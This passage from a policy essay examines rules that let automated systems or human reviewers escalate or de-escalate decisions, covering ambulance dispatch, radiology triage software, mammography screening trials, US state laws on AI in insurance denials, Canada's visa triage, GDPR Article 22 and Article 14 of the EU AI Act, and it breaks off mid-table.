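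If dispatchers cannot pick out sicker patients, they upgrade serious cases only by chance. In Quebec, about one in 14 patients whom the standard codes left below CHARLIE needed urgent transport, so random upgrades would send about 13 unnecessary urgent responses for each useful one. The best remaining argument for the right to upgrade is that it lets dispatchers act on rare facts that the scripts don't cover, such as the headache patient who knows he is about to lose consciousness. A handful of such calls could justify the right even if they were too few to noticeably change the average.

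The London study examined only upgrades, so it provides no evidence on whether dispatchers could safely lower codes. There is some evidence from England on clinicians who do this work. The Independent reported in 2023 that clinicians would call back about 40% of callers in category 2, the second most urgent group. It also reported that in trials in London and the West Midlands, clinicians had advised nearly half of those they called back to seek care elsewhere. According to Patient Safety Learning, a pilot cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. The saving may have been small because three of the four ambulance trusts still sent an ambulance as soon as one was free. The fourth, West Midlands, delayed some dispatches by up to 23 minutes to allow time for the clinician's call.

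A pilot without reported incidents is modest evidence of safety, because an incident appears in the records only if someone connects a bad outcome with the earlier decision. Redirecting emergency calls away from an ambulance has nevertheless become routine. In Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services* (2026), a minister says that clinicians in the East of England did this for 121,305 calls in 2025. England's ambulance services therefore already remove a good deal of caution, but they let only people with clinical training do so.

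### When only the software can escalate

In American radiology, triage software holds the escalate-only right. It analyses each scan in a hospital's queue and alerts clinicians to any that look urgent, such as one showing a possible brain bleed, so that someone reads them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this class of software in 21 CFR 892.2080, which FindLaw reproduces. Such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the ordinary standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". It also may not highlight a suspicious spot on the image; the FDA puts software that does so in a separate class (*Federal Register*, 2020).

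Under this rule, a radiologist still reads a scan that the software wrongly ignores. This is a strong protection, but a seriously ill patient whose scan was missed may still wait longer, because moving some scans forward delays others if the number of radiologists stays the same. The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their triage is effective, for example by showing that prioritised images are reviewed sooner. It doesn't mention measuring the delay to the other images.

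Manufacturers still bring such products to market. Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026) reports a2z Radiology's third clearance for software that triages scans of the abdomen and pelvis. For each clearance, a manufacturer normally submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

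In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to waive that step for some triage, detection and diagnosis software (*Federal Register*, 2025, docket FDA-2025-P-5560). A manufacturer of triage software would have qualified if it already had one clearance in the same class, monitored its products after sale and met transparency and training requirements. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, and the waiver would have covered only software that still fitted the class. The petition would therefore have reduced the checks on triage software that could still only escalate scans, not drop them from the queue.

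The American College of Radiology (2026) told the FDA that its members feared the change would shift responsibility for safety onto hospitals, and that small practices might be unable to verify a product's performance themselves. The FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency reviewed several years of submissions under one product code and found that it had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of performance tests or results. Many of the submissions came from manufacturers that already had a clearance.

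The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a device less safe. When software marks a mammogram as suspicious, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether it was right. In any design that relies on a human check, the reviewer may therefore be unable to recognise the software's mistakes at the time. The petitioner could still use the normal route after the denial, and its own triage software had received clearance on 3 March, according to an FDA (2026) record.

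### What software could save by lowering scrutiny

The main objection to the American rule is that software may be good at recognising scans that need less attention, and radiologists could spend the time saved on other patients. The best test comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones.

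*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are the nearest measure of what the radiologists missed. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

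| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings than those in the control group, or about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07, and found 338 cancers compared with 262. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target but did not establish that interval cancers fell.

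The difference in sensitivity overstates how many interval cancers the software prevented. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but judging from the published rates, that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have surfaced before the next screening. Some may never have caused harm. Others may have been caught at a later screening, though finding a dangerous cancer earlier is still valuable.

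The trial also does not isolate the effect of lowering scrutiny. The software both removed a second reader from most scans and marked suspicious areas for the remaining reader, so the marks may have produced the extra detections while the triage produced the saving in work. This hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole package, but it is important when deciding whether software should have a right to lower scrutiny, because the same right without the marks might have led to fewer detections.

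An escalate-only design can also find more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a threshold, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading, but the design still requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, so it cannot reduce those readings as the Swedish trial did.

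Software can also lower scrutiny without any formal right to do so. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI support. With AI, their sensitivity after discussion fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, so these rates would not carry over directly. But if the lack of a mark can make a radiologist less suspicious, the lack of an alert from triage software might do the same, even where the regulation guarantees that someone reads the scan.

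The Swedish result weakens the argument from pressure in cases where software lowers the level of caution. A fixed score threshold stays the same at the end of a busy shift, and a hospital can check afterwards whether staff followed it. A manager who is short of radiologists could still change the threshold, just as an ambulance service can redefine its categories.

The argument from irreversible harm is stronger when lowering scrutiny means that nobody looks at all. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, cutting readings as the Swedish trial did would leave some scans unread. Europe has begun to allow this. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for its software to report normal breast screenings in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist.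 The Swedish trial cannot show whether that is safe, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

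## The view that machines may grant but only people may refuse

Some software reports normal mammograms without a radiologist and leaves the harder cases to people. Some governments now divide decisions about requests in a similar way. Software may approve a treatment, an insurance claim or part of a visa application, but only a person may refuse it. Here, escalating a case means refusing all or part of a request.

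The main argument for this division is that a refusal harms a particular person, who deserves reasons and someone to hold responsible. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington State's law on insurers' use of AI, argues in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should be able to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm". An approval gives the applicant what they wanted, so they have nothing to contest and benefit from getting it sooner. Automating approvals also leaves clinicians more time for the remaining requests.

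Health insurance offers a further argument. Many American insurers require prior authorization, meaning they decide before treatment whether it is medically necessary. The doctor or other provider treating the patient submits the request, so an automatic approval follows a clinician's judgment, while an automatic refusal overrules it. No such professional supports a visa application, so automatic approval needs a stronger justification there.

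Approvals can also do harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down. A needless operation can also injure the patient. But the extra cost is spread over thousands of policyholders, and a patient who got the treatment they asked for is unlikely to complain. The errors that stay hidden are therefore mostly mistaken approvals, whereas in bail decisions they are needless detentions.

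This division is a both-flag rule, because a request fails only if the software declines to approve it and a person then refuses it. In the earlier example, having a clinician decide the 170 flagged requests would cut wrongful refusals from 90 to 13.5 but raise wrongful approvals from 20 to 44.

### California's SB 1120

The best-known law of this kind, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), applies to health plans and insurers that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary, whether before, during or after treatment. The software must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, as applicable, and may not rely solely on group data. Regulators may inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

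The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case may make that decision. The clinician must consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

California already allowed only a competent clinician to deny or modify care on these grounds. SB 1120 added the limits on software and the list of what the clinician must consider.

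Insurers' letters are asymmetric too. An approval only has to specify the approved service, while a denial must explain the reasons, the criteria and the clinical grounds, and tell the patient how to file a grievance. The provider's copy of a denial must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so an insurer cannot fully automate a denial as it can an approval letter.

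### Does California permit automatic approval?

No clause in SB 1120 expressly allows software to approve care, and one sentence seems to forbid it: "A determination of medical necessity shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another competent professional. A decision that care *is* necessary is also a determination of medical necessity. The law firm DLA Piper reads the sentence this broadly in *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024).

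California's regulators have not jointly settled the matter. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024) requires a clinician only for denials, delays and modifications. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the broader sentence and does not discuss approvals.

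The bill's history is no clearer. The first version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* would have required a physician to supervise AI tools that informed decisions to approve, modify or deny requests. By July 2024 the operative clause covered only denials, delays and modifications, although the committee's summary still mentioned approvals. Legislators later replaced that clause with the present, broader wording.

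The rest of the statute supports the narrow reading. The disputed sentence refers back to a provision that limits only who may deny or modify a request, and another provision lets "health plan personnel" approve requests without mentioning a licence. SB 1120 also regulates the information on which software "bases its determination", which would make little sense if software could not make determinations. The statute therefore probably does not prohibit automatic approval, though it does not expressly authorise it and a court could disagree. Software that approves care would still have to meet the general rules on patient data, discrimination and inspection.

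The ban on delays may also apply when software approves some requests at once and sends the rest to a clinician, because the second group waits as a result of the software's assessment of medical necessity. The clinician normally has up to five business days after receiving the necessary information, or 72 hours in urgent cases. If a decision within those limits doesn't count as delayed, the sorting is lawful, but SB 1120 doesn't define delay.

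### How other states draw the line

Washington removed the ambiguity about approvals. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), algorithms may "process and approve" prior authorization requests, but a clinician must review any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An earlier version combined that permission with California's sentence about determinations, so it appeared both to allow and to forbid automatic approval.

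Washington also makes approvals difficult to withdraw. Once an insurer has authorised treatment, it may not refuse payment because it has changed its mind about medical necessity. It can reopen the approval if the provider or patient materially misrepresented the facts, or if the coverage was lawfully cancelled. The patient can therefore rely on an automatic approval even when the software made a mistake.

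More than a dozen states now regulate AI in insurers' coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table compares eight of them. The entries for Iowa and Utah are based on the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

| State | Approval by software | Software's part in a denial | Human review required | Effective |
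|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Not expressly addressed | May not deny, delay or modify care | Clinician considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 815 | Not addressed | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | No new review duty | September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Washington, SB 5395 | Allowed | May not be the sole means | Much the same as California's | June 2026 |
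| Arizona, HB 2175 | Not addressed | Not named | Medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement | After 30 June 2026 |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | Initial review allowed | May not be the sole basis | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial | July 2026 |
| Colorado, HB26-1139 | May assist with "expedited approvals" | May not be the sole basis | Clinician reviews and approves the denial | January 2027 |
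| Georgia, SB 444 | May take part in decisions | May not issue a denial before human review | Clinical peer takes part, and software may not supersede that person's judgement | January 2027 |
| Utah, SB 319 | Not prohibited | May not be the sole source relied on | Reviewer uses independent medical judgement | January 2027 |

Summaries can make these laws look more alike than they are. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists Arizona among four states that passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care. An earlier version in the Arizona House explicitly banned such denials, but the final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), does not mention AI. It regulates the medical director's review regardless of what produced the recommendation, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing that its software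 is too simple to count as AI.

States that forbid AI only as the sole basis for a denial still allow software to recommend one and a clinician to agree. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) comes closest to describing this, since it requires human review and "approval of the denial". Reviewing a drafted denial is a different task for a clinician from deciding a request without a draft.

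An insurer can partially refuse a claim by downcoding it, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), Indiana and Illinois passed laws in 2026 to prevent AI from downcoding claims without oversight by a physician. Without such rules, an insurer could comply with a ban on automated denials and still let software reduce what it pays.

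### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The software can approve the eligibility of routine applications, which includes whether the applicant seems likely to leave Canada when the visit ends. An officer must still decide whether the person is admissible, for instance by checking for a criminal record or a security risk. According to the department's published algorithmic impact assessment, the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal. If it doesn't approve eligibility, an officer assesses it in the usual way.

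Software therefore approves only one part of the visa application, and an officer can still refuse the application on the other part. This partly addresses the worry about mistaken approvals, because a person makes the checks most closely connected with public safety. The one-way limit comes from the department's policy. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows officers to use automated systems to make decisions and doesn't restrict them to favourable ones, so the department could change the design without Parliament amending that provision.

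### Article 22 and the German exception

The general rule on automated decisions in European data protection law covers both approvals and refusals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

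The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, but Article 22 itself doesn't mention refusals. EU legislators could have written a one-way rule, as they did in the directive on data processing by police and criminal courts, adopted on the same day. Article 11 of that directive refers to decisions with an "adverse legal effect". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and that draft also doesn't distinguish between granting and refusing.

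Germany used the exception for national law to create such a distinction for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act permits a fully automated decision on an insurance claim if the insurer grants what the person asked for. This helps where the contract exception may not apply, such as when a driver injures someone who has no contract with the driver's insurer, and that insurer pays the claim. The section also allows such decisions to use health data.

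The same section of German law lets software refuse some claims in part. An insurer may automate a decision that applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, with no human review in advance, even if it pays less than the person claimed. It must tell the person, no later than when it announces the reduction, that they can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. This is reasonable if the fee rules really settle the amount, but the patient has to notice any mistake and ask for a person to step in.

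### Clinicians can sign refusals in bulk

A rule that only people may refuse achieves little if they sign whatever the software sends them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each treatment with the diagnosis and sent mismatches to doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files.

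Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that sped up payment for routine procedures and did not use AI. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. This matters because a patient who has already had a test faces a bill rather than an untreated illness. But an unexpected bill can still do serious harm, and Cigna's reply does not explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds.

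SB 1120 would cover such a system despite both distinctions if the refusals were based on medical necessity, since the law applies to any software tool and to reviews after treatment. But the doctors at Cigna did sign the refusals. A clinician who signs every refusal she receives has only formal authority over them.

The usual reply is to specify a minimum review. California and Washington list what the clinician must consider, and Arizona and Utah require independent judgement. None of these laws sets a minimum time, but a clinician who decides in about a second cannot have read the provider's recommendation and the patient's history, so the insurer's records of when she opened the file could prove a breach. It would be harder to prove that someone who kept each file open for two minutes had thought about it.

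Audits could find such patterns if regulators asked for the right records. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of automated systems at any time. Colorado requires insurers to ensure that their AI systems keep audit logs. But a log of what the software did won't reveal a hurried human review unless it also records what the clinician opened, for how long, and how often she disagreed. California's rule about telephone numbers may also help, because a doctor who signed 60,000 such denials in a month would have to put her name and a direct number or extension on every letter to a provider.

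Appeals are another check, but they help only the patients who use them. Insurers' trade associations told the California committee that independent medical review already resolved disagreements between clinicians. According to ProPublica, however, a Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If the rest pay the bill or give up, many mistaken denials can go uncorrected.

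New reporting rules will show some of this. The American Medical Association's *State legislative update AI health care* describes a Maryland law that gives the insurance commissioner quarterly information on whether software contributed to adverse decisions. Washington requires larger insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI aided. They must also list, for several types of care, the ten billing codes with the highest share of requests denied at first and then approved on appeal. But Washington's law doesn't require separate reversal rates for denials with and without AI, so the reports may not show whether the software causes clinicians to make more mistakes. Even separate rates would cover only people who appealed. To estimate the error rate across all denials, a regulator would need other clinicians to review a random sample of them.

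### A missing approval can become a warning

Even a careful reviewer may treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. If a visa officer knows that software has already approved the routine applications, those left in the queue look more suspicious. She would be partly right, since they are more likely to deserve refusal. But she is supposed to provide an independent check. If she counts the lack of approval against an applicant, her errors will overlap with the software's, and she will prevent fewer wrongful refusals.

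A ban on recommending refusal doesn't remove this problem, because people can still take a missing approval as a sign to refuse. The ban is still better than using software that can recommend only the harsher outcome, such as a tool used in US immigration detention. Under the ban, a missing approval may have an innocent explanation, such as an unusual job or an incomplete form, and the officer has no drafted refusal to sign.

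An earlier version of the Texas law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, contained a much wider ban that would have stopped insurers from using automated systems to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. The final law forbids using them to make a denial, "wholly or partly". A clinician who relies heavily on a software warning has arguably let the software make part of the decision, but legislators removed the words that would have made this clear.

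The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a label such as "needs further review" could count as a decision if officers nearly always refused the people who received it, even if the officers had the formal power to decide otherwise.

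An organisation can also hide the software's result from reviewers and add to their queue some requests that the software would have approved. Reviewers can then infer less from a request's presence in the queue, and the organisation can measure how often they refuse requests that the software would have granted. In the worked example, adding 170 such requests at random would double the clinician's reading, and about four of them ought to fail. The patients in the other 166 cases would wait longer for an approval they could have had at once, so a smaller sample may be a better compromise.

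## The views that overrides should run both ways, or be fewer

Rules that stop dispatchers from lowering a code, or software from refusing a claim, let them act in only one direction. Some critics want the people who oversee a system to be able to override it in both directions. Others think reviewers already override too many good decisions, or that agencies rely on reviewers to make up for bad tools.

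### Correcting only one kind of error

An organisation that puts a person in charge of a system's decisions usually tells the public that she will catch its mistakes, and it may blame her when she doesn't. Supporters of two-way rights argue that she doesn't really oversee the system if she can correct mistakes in only one direction.

How much a reviewer can correct depends on which errors the system makes. The system in the worked example produces 20 misses and 90 false alarms. A perfect reviewer with an escalate-only right could correct the misses, which are 18% of the errors, and one with a de-escalate-only right could correct the false alarms, which are 82%. But if a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the misses cause 82% of the harm, and the escalate-only reviewer could prevent all of that 82%. The argument for two-way rights is therefore strongest where both kinds of error do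 serious harm, as in policing, and weaker in ambulance dispatch.

Two-way rights also matter if a system treats groups differently. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of one group's non-serious cases and 10% of another's. Even a perfect reviewer who can only escalate would leave both figures unchanged, because she cannot clear anyone. If she could also de-escalate, she could close the gap.

An organisation can make reviewers more cautious about one kind of error without forbidding overrides in either direction. The EDPS suggests training them to watch especially for false positives or for false negatives, depending on the context. Its examples are a bank that blocks a legitimate payment and a hospital that fails to detect breast cancer. Reviewers can still correct a clear mistake of the other kind. They can also ignore the instruction, so it offers less protection than a ban if the organisation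 has reason to distrust their judgement.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adopts the two-way view for high-risk systems, which include many of those that police forces, courts and employers use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

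Article 14 does not limit the direction of an override, so an officer who can reverse an output can raise or lower a risk rating. A tool that let officers only raise ratings would therefore be hard to reconcile with the article, although overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The powers also belong to the people the organisation assigns to oversight, who need not include everyone who uses the system. The Act lists AI that classifies emergency calls as high-risk. A control room with such a system could probably still forbid call handlers to lower a call's category, as long as a clinician on duty oversaw the system and could raise or lower categories. If nobody on duty could lower a category, the rule would be much harder to defend.

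The power to stop a system can favor one side even though it looks neutral, because its effect depends on what happens by default once the system is off. Applicants wait for their money if a welfare agency stops software that approves claims, but payments may go out unchecked if it stops software that flags possible fraud. Article 14 doesn't specify for whom the halted state must be safe.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras against a watchlist, Article 14 adds a one-way rule. The organisation using the system may act on a match only if at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If escalating means acting on a match, this is a both-flag rule with two reviewers. Two reviewers like the one in the worked example would cut false alarms from 90 to about 2 and raise misses from 20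 to about 61, if the system's and reviewers' errors were all independent. That can be a good trade-off where a false match may lead to an innocent person's arrest, since a missed match leaves the police roughly where they would have been without the software.

Errors are more likely to be independent if neither reviewer sees the other's answer. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, a second operator confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing the other's opinion. The parallel version fits the word "separately" better and limits the influence of the first opinion. But both people still start from a match the software proposed, so they may make the same mistake.

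The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that help companies comply, and the European Commission argued for more time. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

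The amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 treats older systems more leniently. A system on the market or in use before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that installs a recruitment tool in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody substantially redesigns it.

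### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

A legal power to override has little effect if the reviewer cannot or will not use it. The EDPS's 2025 paper, which does not interpret the law, describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, covering the technology, how people interact with it, and how people behave.

A system may not refer unusual cases to a person, contrary to one assumption about the technology. It may fail to detect that a case is unusual, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to refer the case. A welfare system, for example, should alert staff when an applicant's income records conflict with the income declared. A reviewer who sees only the cases the system refers cannot correct the rest, whatever her formal rights.

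Another mistaken assumption is that overseers have authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Staff with the power to override may also have little reason to use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The right to override in a recipient's favor was little help to people with false debts because the employer discouraged staff from using it.

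The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A two-way right would let such reviewers undo a fair system's decisions as well as correct a biased system's.

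The EDPS recommends techniques such as Threat Image Projection, used in X-ray screening, to keep reviewers alert. The software inserts realistic fake threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener whether she caught them. Planted threats test only for misses, so an organisation that gives reviewers a two-way right would also need to plant harmless items that the system appears to have flagged, and count how many the reviewers clear.

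The EDPS does not think better reviewers can fix every system. If a system is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, human oversight may only make it look legitimate. The EDPS therefore wants institutional review alongside human oversight, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and it wants organisations to reject some uses outright, including emotion recognition in recruitment.

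### Do people make accurate tools worse?

One argument for fewer overrides is that people often do better when they accept an accurate tool's answer. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) studied judges who see a risk tool's advice before deciding whether to release a defendant. Judges generally don't have to follow the advice. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

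Judges who departed from the tool's advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to factors such as a defendant's criminal history and the grade of the charge. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool. The characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation among judges unexplained, so a defendant's chance of release may depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

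Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed it more often, courts could release more people and reduce these disparities without affecting public safety.

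This comparison avoids part of the selective labels problem because it covers all the defendants assigned to each group of judges, so nobody has to guess how a particular detained person would have behaved after release. But it requires the two groups of judges to have had similar defendants, and it may miss a small difference between them. The forecast also assumes that reluctant judges, if they released more people, would choose whom to release as well as the judges who already release more.

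The RAND result concerns only overrides of advice to release, so it provides no evidence against letting judges release people whom the tool would detain. It supports a one-way rule restricting judges' power to detain people against the tool's advice at least as well as it supports fewer overrides in general. Judges in New York City also lean towards the stricter outcome. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), the city's tool recommended release without bail for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, but judges granted it to 25%.

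Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the effect of overrides more directly. They asked 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

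The experiment randomly assigned 108 participants to a group whose estimates were used unchanged, and 184 to a group who could adjust them by any amount. In the second group, 40% of the time, participants received estimates from the source they had not chosen. Everyone earned more for accurate predictions, but nobody learned during the experiment how accurate they had been.

| Result | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
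|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the model | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in own predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the model's estimates made people more willing to use the model and more confident in their predictions, but the predictions became slightly worse. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply accepting them. But they changed the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and made smaller changes when they did.

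*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' post on Oxford Law Blogs, says that people were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than another person's. In the full paper, people adjusted both about equally often but changed the model's estimates by smaller amounts. This is some evidence of automation bias, but weaker than the post suggests.

The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 of a percentile, and people had little chance to improve the estimates. They had the same facts as the model, and an estimate was badly wrong only when a student did much better or worse than those facts suggested, which nobody could have seen from the profile. By contrast, a dispatcher whose caller mentions an unusual condition has information that the software lacks. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and access to information could change the result, but they note that experts may also give less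 weight to good advice.

The experiment measured the size of the errors, not whether predictions were too high or too low. It therefore gives a reason to doubt unrestricted adjustment by people with no extra information, but it cannot show whether allowing adjustments in only one direction would have helped.

### Green's case for judging the tool first

The other argument for relying less on individual overrides comes from Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

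Green argues that the evidence does not support relying on any of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. People with real discretion often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Making oversight meaningful usually involves explaining the tool to the reviewer, but explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

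He traces much of the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine. A reviewer who predicts reoffending less accurately than a tool has no obvious way to tell which of its predictions are wrong.

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes people less critical of a tool and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed the investigation. But the chief and the companies had chosen to deploy the system, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that no form of human review could have made the system acceptable and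 that police facial recognition should be banned. Article 14's two-person check would therefore not satisfy him, even without its exceptions.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

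Green and supporters of two-way rights also interpret override rates differently. European and British data protection bodies warn that if staff agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent overrides would then suggest healthy oversight. Green answers that if officials trust a tool only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

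Green does not want algorithms to run alone. Under his proposal, an agency would have to publish a written justification before adopting a tool for an important decision. It would first check whether the use crosses a "red line" that no improvement in accuracy could excuse. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given the harm that errors could do. The table shows the arrangement he recommends for each combination of discretion and trustworthiness.

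| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
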